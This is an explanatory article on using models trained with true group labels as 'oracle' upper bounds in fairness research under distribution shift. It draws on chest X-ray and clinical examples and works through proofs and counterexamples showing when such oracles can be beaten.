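# Models given true group labels as upper bounds in tests of fairness under distribution shift, with a focus on healthcare

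## What an oracle group-label baseline is and how it is used

In research on fair machine learning, an oracle group-label baseline is a reference model trained with information that the method under test does not receive, usually each person's true group, such as sex, race or age band. Researchers score both on the same test, and many treat the oracle's score as the best achievable result. This comparison is especially appealing in medicine, where hospitals often lack good records of patients' groups and a model built at one hospital may be used at another.

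In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to recognise chest X-rays with no sign of disease. The training images came from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, and the test images from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection. A false positive here is a sick patient whom the model labels healthy. On the Stanford images, the false-positive rates for women and men differed by 0.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving women's rate 3.2 points higher.

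The researchers could measure this gap because both collections record sex. If the new hospital did not record sex reliably, its staff could not see the gap, let alone train a model to remove it. Race data has this problem, since only two of the six chest X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used include it. A developer who lacks group labels needs a method that works without them. To judge that method, she needs to know how well the classifier would have done with the labels, which is what an oracle baseline measures.

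### Groups, gaps and shifts

A group label is the group recorded for a person or example. It may name a single attribute, such as sex, or combine an attribute with the class the model has to predict. In the X-ray case, combining sex with the class gives four groups: sick women, sick men, healthy women and healthy men.

Worst-group accuracy is accuracy in the group where the model does worst. A fairness gap is the difference between groups in a chosen measure. Yang and colleagues chose the false-positive rate for the "no finding" label and the false-negative rate for diseases, since either error can delay a sick patient's treatment. A model can have a small fairness gap and still have low worst-group accuracy. For example, a model that misreads half the scans in every group has a worst-group accuracy of 50% but no gap in accuracy between groups.

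Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. For example, 10.0% of the images in CheXpert carry the label "No Finding", compared with 39.8% in MIMIC-CXR. The images and the rate of disease within each demographic group can also differ between hospitals. A test is in-distribution when its data come from the training source and out-of-distribution when they come from another source.

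Models often perform poorly for a group because of a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the outcome that holds in the training data but not where the model is used. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. The model had learned to treat chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and these objects appeared at different rates in men's and women's scans. When researchers balanced the test data for the objects, the model performed equally well for both sexes.

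### Training with and without group labels

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the model settings θ that give the lowest average loss ℓ (a numerical penalty for error) over all n training examples, where x is the input and y the correct answer:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

The formula does not include groups. The model can do badly on a small group without changing the average much.

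Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average with a maximum. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied it to large neural networks. With P_g standing for the distribution of examples in group g, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta;x,y)\right]$$

The objective is to find the model whose highest expected loss across the groups is lowest. This protects against distribution shift, under the assumption that future data will be some unknown mixture of the same groups. The expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the loss in the worst group. In practice, the training algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weight of groups with high loss, and scales each model update by the weight of the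 example's group.

Group-balanced resampling is simpler. It draws training examples so that each of the k groups turns up equally often, which amounts to minimising the plain average of the group losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta;x,y)\right]$$

A group with fifty examples then counts for as much as a group with thousands.

A hypothetical example shows how the three objectives differ. Suppose 95% of the training examples belong to group 1 and 5% to group 2, and the developer can choose among three models.

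| Model | Loss in group 1 | Loss in group 2 | Ordinary average (ERM) | Balanced average (resampling) | Highest group loss (Group DRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.205 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

ERM selects model A, resampling selects B and Group DRO selects C. Compared with B, model C does a further 0.08 worse on group 1 and only 0.02 better on group 2. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021) warns against a closely related trade-off, in which developers let performance on the easier groups fall to the level of the hardest group.

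Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM, resampling and Group DRO on data with known spurious correlations. One dataset, Waterbirds, consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for resampling and 91.4% for Group DRO. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" tend to accompany contradictions, resampling did worse than ERM (64.8% against 66.4%), while Group DRO reached 77.7%.

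Those figures required careful tuning. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces used to test recognition of blond hair, blond men are rare. Group DRO with standard settings had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, the same as ERM. The network was large enough to fit every training image, so the training loss was close to zero in all groups, leaving Group DRO almost no worst-group loss to reduce. With early stopping and the same group labels, its worst-group accuracy rose to 88.3%. An oracle's score therefore depends on its training as well as its group labels.

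### What different oracles receive

Researchers use the word "oracle" for several kinds of reference, which differ in what extra information comes in and at what moment.

A training oracle is a model trained with the true group label of every training example, usually with group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues assume that the group is not observed at test time, so the model predicts from the input alone. The X-ray classifier would be trained on scans with the patient's correct sex attached, then classify new patients' scans without it.

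An input oracle receives true side information when it makes a prediction. For example, a rule that applies different decision thresholds to women and men requires each patient's sex before it can return an answer. A hospital with unreliable records of patients' sex cannot apply this rule properly, even if the labels in the training data were accurate.

A target oracle is a model trained on data from the test domain. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) built two of them for intensive-care records and chest X-rays from several sites. They trained the first only on data from the test site and the second on data from all sites, both with plain ERM. They call the oracles' performance "an informal upper bound" for the eight methods they study, and use the gap between the oracle and ordinary ERM as a rough measure of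 how much the test site differs from the training sites. Target oracles use no group labels, so they measure how much performance is lost by having no local data. The oracle trained only on the test site will also learn any spurious correlations there. Outside medicine, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, reproduces results on images made of four tiles and labels the 85.5% average accuracy of training on test-domain data as an "upper bound".

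A selection oracle uses target data to pick the best of a set of trained models. It does no further training, so it can never do better than the best model in the set. Yang and colleagues used this kind of oracle to choose the model with the smallest fairness gap on the new hospital's data. They then asked how much larger the gap became when they had to choose using only data from the training source.

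*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) defined a similar rule, which chooses a model's settings by its accuracy on data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited each algorithm to twenty evaluations on that data and asked researchers to disclose when a result was obtained this way. They did not regard the resulting score as an upper bound. It can be too optimistic, because the rule uses test-domain data, or too pessimistic, because the limit on evaluations leaves fewer settings to try.

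### From a training method to a yardstick

In the 2019 work, Group DRO was the new method and ERM was the baseline. Group DRO became a baseline itself once researchers tried to get the same benefit without group labels. In *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues presented GEORGE, a method that trains an ordinary ERM model, clusters the examples of each class by the model's internal features, and then runs Group DRO with the clusters in place of true groups. For comparison, they also ran Group DRO with the true group labels and called it the "oracle".

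They also reported how far GEORGE had travelled from ERM towards that oracle. This share of the gap closed is a method's gain over ERM divided by the oracle's gain over ERM:

$$\text{share of the gap closed}=\frac{\text{method}-\text{ERM}}{\text{oracle}-\text{ERM}}$$

In a hypothetical example, worst-group accuracy is 60% for ERM, 78% for the method and 84% for the oracle. The method improves on ERM by 18 points and the oracle by 24, so the method achieves 18/24, or 75%, of the oracle's gain.

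GEORGE closed "up to 62%" of the gap between ERM and the oracle. The 62% comes from a handwritten-digit task where ERM scored 93.9% and the oracle 96.8%. That gap is only 2.9 points, so small changes in accuracy would shift the percentage considerably. The accuracies in the same table give 47% for Waterbirds and 25% for CelebA. Sohoni and colleagues also tested on photographs of skin lesions, using AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one. For the benign lesions that had needed a biopsy to diagnose, GEORGE reached 0.881 and the oracle 0.876, a difference no larger than the spread between training runs.

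A year later, *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reported the share of the gap closed as its main result. Its method, JTT, first trains an ERM model briefly and collects the training examples that the model gets wrong. It then trains a second model, giving those examples much more weight. A briefly trained model is expected to rely on the spurious correlation, so its mistakes should fall mostly on groups where the correlation fails. The table gives worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks; the last, CivilComments, involves classifying online comments as toxic or non-toxic.

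| Benchmark | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% |

The abstract's figure, that JTT closes 75% of the gap, is the mean of the four shares. The highest share, on CivilComments, needs some care because the oracle was trained without the group labels used to score it. CivilComments has 16 overlapping groups, defined by which identities a comment mentions and whether it is toxic, and Group DRO cannot handle overlapping groups. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the oracle on four coarser groups, which recorded whether a comment mentioned any identity but not which one, and scored it on the 16. They add that simply balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well as Group DRO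 on this benchmark.

JTT still uses group labels to choose settings such as the length of training. Liu and colleagues chose these settings on a validation set, a smaller body of data kept apart from the training set, for which they had group labels. JTT scored 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA when they chose by worst-group accuracy on that set, but 62.5% and 40.6% when they chose by average accuracy, which requires no group labels. With a group-labeled validation set of only 119 images, it still scored 86.9% on Waterbirds, but with half as many images it scored 76.0%.

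The table compares a method that has a few group labels with an oracle that has many. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that choosing models by worst-group accuracy should count as oracle selection, at least for methods presented as needing no group information. This applies widely because, as Alloula and colleagues note, many methods described as needing no group labels still need them for validation or tuning.

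Later papers kept the oracle comparison and stated more carefully which methods used which labels. *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (2023) treats Group DRO as an oracle because no other method in its comparison trains on group annotations. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) marks whether each method uses group labels in training and in validation. Group DRO uses them in both, JTT only in validation, and GEORGE in neither. The paper takes its Group DRO scores from earlier work, including the 90.7% for Waterbirds that Sohoni and colleagues reported in 2020. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) makes the same distinctions and reuses the 91.4% from 2019. Reusing scores saves computing time, but the new method may have benefited from several years of improvements in training practice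 that the oracle's old scores don't reflect.

### What the comparison is for

An oracle baseline helps people decide whether group labels are worth the money and effort of collecting them. Labeling the toxicity data, for example, is expensive because someone has to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. If a model trained with labels scores 84 and the best method without them scores 78, the labels would add an estimated six points. If the oracle scores only 79, a hospital has much less reason to start collecting sensitive data to improve accuracy.

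The comparison can also show whether a problem is solvable. Sohoni and colleagues separate two reasons why a model may fail a group: imbalance, where the group is too rare to matter in the average, and "inherent hardness", the lowest worst-group error that any model could reach. In their worked example, as the rare groups shrink towards nothing, the worst-group accuracy of an ERM classifier falls towards zero while that of Group DRO approaches 100%. The failure in that example is due entirely to imbalance, and training with group labels fixes it. When an oracle does well on real data, a developer without labels knows that a model can learn the rare group's cases and has a score to aim for.

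A poor oracle score is harder to interpret, since the fault may lie in the task or, as with the 41.1% on CelebA, in the training. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* offers a simple check, which is whether any available model performs acceptably on each group alone. If none does so on women's scans, no reweighting of women and men will produce a model that is acceptable for both. On CheXpert, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* reports a worst-group accuracy of 74.5% for Group DRO, against 78.9% on average. The model had group labels in training and still misclassified about a quarter of the scans in its worst group, and a developer cannot determine from the score alone how much of that error could be removed.

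Many researchers go further and treat the oracle as an upper bound. Liu and colleagues describe Group DRO as a method that "upper bounds the performance we can expect without any training group annotations", and Alloula and colleagues observe that work on bias often uses methods trained on group labels as the upper bound. Taken literally, this means that no method without group labels can achieve a higher worst-group accuracy than a model trained with the true ones. The idea is plausible because a developer who has the labels can always ignore them, but guaranteeing it for a particular trained model requires further conditions.

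## When true group labels must give the best result

For an idealised oracle the guarantee does hold, and the proof takes one line. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of models that a developer could end up with, such as every possible setting of one neural network. Write $R_g(h)$ for the risk of model $h$ in group $g$, meaning its expected loss or error rate on people from that group. The oracle $h^\ast$ is a model in the set whose worst-group risk is as low as possible:

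$$h^\ast\in\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\ \max_{g}\ R_g(h)$$

Every other model $h$ in the set then satisfies

$$\max_{g} R_g(h^\ast)\ \le\ \max_{g} R_g(h)$$

because that is what a minimum is. A method without group labels still returns some model from $\mathcal{H}$, so its worst-group risk can't be lower than the oracle's. It could be equal, since the method may reach the same model by another route.

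The argument is nearly a tautology, and all the difficulty lies in its conditions:

- The groups in the oracle's training objective are the groups in the test.
- The test measures the quantity that the oracle minimises.
- The rival model comes from the same set of models and receives the same inputs.
- The test population is the training population, which stops being true when a model moves to another hospital.
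- The developer knows the true risk in each group, as she would with unlimited data.
- Training finds the exact minimum.

Nobody has unlimited data, so every real oracle breaks at least one of these.

An oracle with true group labels can do worse than a method without them if the two choose from different sets of models, a difference that is easy to overlook. *To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two groups take a test with reading $x$. In one group the readings centre on −μ, and people with readings above −μ have the condition. In the other group the readings centre on μ, and people with readings below μ have it. Any rule with a single cut-off is wrong for at least half of one group. A rule that predicts the condition whenever $x$ lies between −μ and μ is almost always right in both groups when μ is large; if the readings have a standard deviation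 of 1 and μ is 3, it errs about once in a billion cases. An oracle with perfect group labels that can choose only single cut-off rules therefore has a worst-group error of at least 50%, while ordinary ERM over interval rules gets close to zero. A new method that starts from a better pretrained network than the oracle did has the same kind of advantage.

### When the test uses another measure

Suppose the oracle minimises worst-group error, and a researcher then compares it with a rival on the fairness gap.

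| Model | Error in group 1 | Error in group 2 | Worst-group error | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 10% | 18% | 18% | 8 points |
| Rival | 19% | 19% | 19% | 0 points |

A rival model can have a smaller gap between groups than the oracle, the model given true group labels, and still be worse for everyone. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down: a developer reaches equality by making the better-off group worse off, with no benefit to anyone else. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical lung cancer model that misses more future cases in Black patients than in white patients. The developer first moves some uncertain Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when further changes of this kind would reduce accuracy too much,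 she can close it by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". The model then misses more cancers in white patients, and Black patients gain nothing.

Developers rarely set out to do this. It happens because a requirement of equality doesn't set the level of performance. Two groups have equal recall (the share of true cases that a model detects) at 90% each or at 20% each. Developers usually pick the most accurate model among those that are equal enough. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy least, and both groups have such predictions, so the most accurate way to reach equality is to raise recall in the worse-off group and lower it in the better-off one. Raising the worse-off group's recall all the way would mean overriding fairly certain predictions, which would reduce accuracy more. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used fairness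 toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and in both the gap shrank partly because performance fell for the better-off group. They also point out that researchers tend to report only the difference between groups, which hides such losses from readers.

Training the oracle to minimise the gap itself makes the ceiling argument apply to the gap, but this helps little, because a model can reach the best possible gap, zero, without group labels. For example, a model that flags every patient as sick has 100% recall in every group, and so no gap in recall.

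A gap between groups can also remain when no model could do better for anybody. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) study Bayes-optimal models, which return the true probability of the outcome given their inputs. They consider several ways groups can differ, such as in the mix of inputs, how common the disease is, or how it presents. Optimal prediction does not ensure equal performance across groups under any of these differences, because the best attainable score depends on the mix of easy and hard cases, which varies between groups.

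In a hypothetical case, the best possible reading of a clear scan is wrong 5% of the time and the best reading of an ambiguous scan is wrong 40% of the time, for women and men alike. If 10% of men's scans and 50% of women's are ambiguous, the lowest attainable error rate is 8.5% for men and 22.5% for women. Any model whose error rates for men and women differ by less than 14 points must have an error rate above 8.5% for men.

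Pfohl and colleagues propose checking for this by comparing each group's performance with that of the whole population, reweighted to have the group's mix of cases. In the example, half of the reweighted population's scans are ambiguous and its error is 22.5%, the same as women's, so the difference disappears. They acknowledge that a bad model can also pass this check. A model that reads ambiguous scans far worse than necessary, but equally badly for both sexes, would show no difference after reweighting.

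The recorded outcome can also be the wrong measure. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) begins with an American programme that offered extra care to patients with high predicted healthcare costs. The model predicted costs well for all groups, but Black patients had more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, because unequal access to care had kept their spending down. An oracle trained with true race labels would be optimal for predicting costs but could be far from optimal for predicting need. Mhasawade and colleagues add that fitting a separate model for each group improves cost predictions but can introduce unfairness with respect to health.

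### When the labels leave out a group

The oracle's guarantee covers only the groups in its training objective. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) notes that methods such as Group DRO offer no guarantee if the population shifts towards a group that nobody defined in advance. For example, if a hospital records two ethnic groups and leaves a third blank, a model trained on the two recorded groups has no guarantee for the third.

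| Model | Error in group 1 (60% of patients) | Error in group 2 (35%) | Error in unrecorded group (5%) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 20% | 25% | 14.25% |
| Q | 15% | 15% | 40% | 16.25% |

Group DRO on the two recorded groups selects Q, because Q's worst-group error on them is 15% and P's is 20%. ERM selects P. On a test that includes the third group, Group DRO, the supposed oracle, has a worst-group error of 40%, compared with 25% for ERM.

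Proposition 3.3 of *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* is a general result about left-out groups. Take a population that divides into at least two groups, and assume that ERM and Group DRO both reach their exact minima. Then there is at least one group $i$ such that, if the developer leaves $i$ out of Group DRO, at least one of two things is true:

1. ERM's model is also optimal for Group DRO on the remaining groups.
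2. Some model that is optimal for the remaining groups has a higher risk on group $i$ than ERM's model has.

The proof starts from the fact that no model has a lower average risk than ERM. A model that did better than ERM in one group and no worse in the others would have a lower average risk, so no such model exists. Any model whose group risks differ from ERM's must therefore do worse than ERM in at least one group.

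Let $M$ be the worst-group risk of the full oracle, which is trained on all groups. Suppose its group risks differ from ERM's. Let $i$ be a group where it does worse than ERM, and let $M'$ be the worst risk over the remaining groups when Group DRO is run again without $i$. $M'$ can't exceed $M$, because it is minimized over fewer groups. If $M'$ is below $M$, the new model must have a risk of at least $M$ on group $i$, or its worst-group risk over all groups would be lower than the full oracle's. $M$ is at least the full oracle's risk on $i$, which is higher than ERM's. If $M'$ equals $M$, the full oracle is an optimal solution for the remaining groups, and it is worse than ERM on $i$. The second outcome follows in both cases.

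In the remaining case, the full oracle has the same group risks as ERM. Let $i$ be the group where ERM does best. Either ERM is still optimal for the other groups, which is the first outcome, or some new model does better on them. The new model must then do worse than ERM on $i$, because otherwise it would have a lower worst-group risk than the full oracle or, if ERM's risk is the same in every group, a lower average risk than ERM.

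This result is quite weak. The paper calls it "an existence result rather than a claim that every omitted group is harmed". It does not bound the size of the harm, which could be tiny. In the first outcome, ERM was already optimal for the incomplete objective, so there may be no harm. In the second, only "some" optimal model has to be worse, so a developer might get a different optimal model that is not.

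The choice of $i$ is a further weakness, because the proof selects a group that ERM serves better than the full oracle does, or the group that ERM serves best, and this will often be the majority. In the earlier example, group 1 makes up 95% of the data, and the three hypothetical models have losses in groups 1 and 2 of 0.10 and 0.60 (model A), 0.20 and 0.30 (B), and 0.28 and 0.28 (C). ERM selects A and the full oracle selects C. If the developer leaves out group 1, Group DRO still selects C, and the loss in the omitted group is 0.28 instead of 0.10. That satisfies the proposition, but the harmed group is 95% of the population, which a hospital is unlikely to overlook. If she leaves out the small group 2, Group DRO selects A, as ERM did. The proposition can therefore be true without any rare group being harmed. The example with the unrecorded ethnic group shows that a rare group can be harmed,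 but experiments are needed to show how often this happens, and the same paper reports some.

Labels finer than the test groups also break the guarantee, though less badly. Suppose the oracle is trained with labels for each combination of sex and age, and the test compares only women and men. The oracle's risk for women is an average over the women's age bands, so it can't exceed the oracle's risk in its worst sex-and-age group. But another model may have a lower risk for the worse-off sex, because its training did not have to limit the risk in every age band.

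### Limited data and inexact training

In practice a developer replaces the true risk in each group with the average loss over a sample, and for a small group that estimate is rough. Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *BARACK*, derive a limit on what this costs. Let $m$ be the number of training examples with group labels, $q$ the rarest group's share of the population, and $\hat{h}$ the model that Group DRO finds from those examples. With high probability,

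$$\max_g R_g(\hat{h})\ \le\ \max_g R_g(h^\ast)+\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{qm}}\right)$$

where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. The result requires a bounded loss that changes smoothly with the model's predictions. Its proof has two steps. First, the average loss over a sample of $k$ examples is within roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the true risk, for all models in the set at once, and the rarest group has about $qm$ examples. Second, if the estimates for all groups are within ε of the truth, then the model with the lowest estimated worst-group risk is within 2ε of the best.

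With 10,000 labelled patients and a rarest group of 1%, $qm$ is 100 and the extra term is of order $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.1. The corresponding term for the average risk over all patients is of order $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.01. The rarest group's sampling error is therefore ten times that of the whole population, and halving it takes four times as many labelled patients, 40,000 in all. Both terms omit constants, so 0.1 does not mean that the oracle will fall ten points short.

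ERM has a similar sampling term but converges to a different risk. As data accumulate, Group DRO approaches the lowest possible worst-group risk, while ERM approaches the worst-group risk of the model with the lowest average risk. Sohoni and colleagues show that for some populations ERM's worst-group risk is at least log(1/q)/log(c) times the best possible, apart from a term that vanishes with more data, where q is the rarest group's share of the population and c is the number of classes. With two classes and a rarest group of 1%, this factor is 6.6. True group labels can therefore be extremely valuable, but only for some populations and only with enough cases to make use of them.

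ERM can outperform an oracle when few examples have group labels. An oracle restricted to 10,000 labelled patients has a sampling term of order 0.1, while ERM trained on a million patients without group labels has one of order 0.01. If ERM's result with unlimited data would not be much worse than the oracle's, ERM may end up ahead. The BARACK method also shows the value of more data. It trains a model on a few true group labels, uses that model to guess the missing ones, and then runs Group DRO on everything. With 32 labelled examples per group, it had higher worst-group accuracy than Group DRO trained only on the examples with true labels, even though its guesses were often wrong. In a task that separated animals from vehicles, the group predictor correctly identified under 70% of the rare aeroplane images. BARACK still reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%, compared with 88.4% for ERM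 and 97.0% for Group DRO with every true label.

The same scaling explains why an oracle can get worse with more groups. In a dataset of 10,000 patients, half of them women, grouping by sex gives two groups of 5,000, with a sampling term of order 0.014. Grouping by sex, five age bands, four racial categories and presence of disease gives 80 groups averaging 125 patients, and the term rises to about 0.09, or more for the smallest groups. With 80 rough estimates, the group with the highest observed loss may well be one that happened to include a few unusual patients, and Group DRO then concentrates on fitting them. The detailed labels contain strictly more information than the coarse ones, and a developer could merge the groups again, but an oracle that uses all of them as given may still perform worse than a model trained with groups based on sex alone.

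Even near-exact optimisation may not help, as the Group DRO result on CelebA without early stopping showed. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reports that several studies found reweighting examples generally has little effect on networks that fit their training data perfectly. Such networks score almost equally well on the training objective, whether it is ERM's or the oracle's, but can perform very differently on new patients. Like early stopping, strong regularisation (a penalty that keeps the model simple) can favour some of these networks over others.

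Group DRO also usually minimises a smooth loss rather than the error rate. The usual choice is cross-entropy, where the loss on an example is −ln(p) and p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose one model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.45 for every patient in the worst group. Its loss there is 0.80, and on a yes-or-no question it is wrong every time. A second model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 for nine patients in ten and 0.0001 for the tenth. Its loss is 1.02 and its error rate is 10%. Minimising cross-entropy selects the first model, even with true group labels. The example is extreme, but it shows that a lower worst-group loss does not guarantee a higher worst-group accuracy.

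### Labels in training and labels at prediction

A training oracle is the best among models that predict from the scan alone. A model that also receives the patient's sex comes from a larger set of models, so it can do better than the oracle without contradicting the argument that the oracle is an upper bound for scan-only models.

With unlimited data, adding the true group label as an input can't make the best model worse for any group. Let $h$ be the best group-blind model, and let $h_s$ be the best model for group $s$ alone. Then $R_s(h_s)\le R_s(h)$ in every group, because $h$ was one of the candidates for $h_s$. Wang and colleagues use this to show that separate models never do worse than a shared one in any group, whether the models can be any functions or must all come from one fixed set.

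The benefit can be large. Suppose that among patients with a certain test result, 30% of women and 70% of men have the disease. A group-aware rule calls the women healthy and the men sick, and is wrong for 30% of each. A group-blind rule must treat both sexes alike, so any fixed answer is wrong for 70% of one sex. Answering at random can lower the error rate for the worse-off sex to 50%. Training with group labels can't improve on that if the model can't tell the patient's sex when it predicts.

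Wang and colleagues find that separate models help most when the same inputs mean different things in the two groups and the groups' inputs look alike. If the inputs look very different, a flexible group-blind model can work out the group for itself. The reason is visible in an identity that Pfohl and colleagues use, in which $a$ runs over the groups:

$$P(Y=1\mid x)=\sum_a P(Y=1\mid x,a)\,P(a\mid x)$$

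When the patient's group is almost certain from the scan $x$, one of the probabilities $P(a\mid x)$ is close to 1, and the best group-blind prediction is almost the same as the best group-aware one. Knowing the group also doesn't help if the outcome depends on it only through the inputs. The benefit can vary between tasks. Using data from a US census survey, Pfohl and colleagues found that adding race and ethnicity as an input improved predictions of enrolment in public health insurance for nearly every group, but improved predictions of income only slightly.

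Real models given true group labels need not give the best result. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) trained logistic regression models to screen 1,152 patients for sleep apnoea, with and without sex and age band as inputs.

| Group | Patients | Error without sex and age | Error with sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
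| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| All | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Overall error fell by a point, but error rose for young men and older women. These errors were measured on the training data, so poor generalisation from small samples can't explain the increases. The model had one adjustment for sex and one for each age band, so its adjustment for older women had to be the sum of the two. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) reduces total error even when that raises error in one group.

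In a constructed example, all 25 young men and all 25 older women have a disease, and none of the 24 young women or 27 older men do. Without group inputs, the best model classifies everyone as healthy and makes 50 mistakes. The best linear model with one term for sex and one for age makes only 24, but it misclassifies every young woman, and the simpler model classified all of them correctly.

Separate models for each group avoid this problem and bring back the shortage of data. Wang and colleagues show that with finite samples, splitting can raise the error of the worse-off group. Suriyakumar and colleagues give a sample size that is enough to make a benefit seen in training carry over to new patients:

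$$n_g\ \ge\ \frac{4D\log\left(\frac{2n_g}{D}+1\right)+\log\left(\frac{8}{\delta}\right)}{\epsilon^2}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of patients in the group, ε the reduction in error seen in training, δ the accepted chance of failure, and $D$ a measure of the model's flexibility, which is 27 for a linear classifier with 26 inputs. For a five-point reduction in error and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires about 450,000 patients in the group. Worst-case formulas like this one often require far more patients than are needed, but the apnoea data contain only 123 women over 60.

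Suriyakumar and colleagues looked for harm in six clinical datasets. They counted a group as harmed if it would have received significantly better predictions from the model without group inputs, or by reporting a different group. When they measured error, logistic regression with simple group inputs harmed at least one group in four of the six datasets. No technique avoided harm in all cases. In a dataset with groups defined by HIV status and age, separate models increased the error for HIV-positive patients over 30 by 10%.

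They also studied a model that predicted death among 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury. Adding sex and race to the model reduced overall test error by 1.4 points but increased it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men in the "other" racial category. Both increases were statistically significant. A developer can fix this by using the group-blind model for those two groups, if she has tested each group separately on enough patients to trust the result.

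That last proviso limits how many attributes are worth considering. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) derives the largest number of yes-or-no attributes, $k$, for which a test of the benefit can keep its probability of error to one in four. With $N$ patients spread evenly over $d=2^k$ groups, and a benefit of size ε on a categorical measure such as right or wrong, the condition amounts to

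$$d\ \le\ (1+\epsilon^2)^{N/d}$$

For 10,000 patients and a benefit of 0.05, three binary attributes give eight groups of 1,250, which is enough for a reliable test. A fourth attribute would leave 625 patients per group, which is too few.

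## What the guarantee covers when the population changes

An idealised oracle with true group labels has the lowest worst-group risk of any model in its set on its training population. Part of this guarantee still holds at another hospital if the distribution of patients within each group stays the same and only the groups' shares change.

Let $q_g$ be the share of group $g$ at the new hospital and $R_g(h)$ the risk of model $h$ in that group. The shares add up to 1, so

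$$\sum_g q_g R_g(h)\ \le\ \sum_g q_g \max_k R_k(h)\ =\ \max_k R_k(h)$$

The overall risk reaches this ceiling when every patient belongs to the worst group, so minimising the worst group's risk is the same as minimising the risk under the worst possible mix of groups. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) note this in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* for patients who have had different combinations of tests. The oracle has the lowest ceiling on overall risk, but another model can have a lower risk at a particular hospital.

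Suppose ERM has an error of 5% in group 1 and 30% in group 2, and the oracle has 15% in both.

| Share of group 2 | Average error of ERM | Average error of the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.25% | 15% |
| 20% | 10% | 15% |
| 40% | 15% | 15% |
| 60% | 20% | 15% |
| 100% | 30% | 15% |

ERM has the lower average error when group 2 makes up less than 40% of patients. The oracle has the lower worst-group error at every mix (15%, versus 30% for ERM) and the smaller fairness gap (zero, versus 25 points). The better model therefore depends on the new hospital's patients and on the measure used.

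Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, give the general crossing point for two groups. They compare ERM with a model that has the same risk $e$ in both groups. If ERM's risks are $R_1$ and $R_2$, with $R_2$ the larger, ERM has the lower or equal average risk when group 1's share is at least

$$\frac{R_2-e}{R_2-R_1}$$

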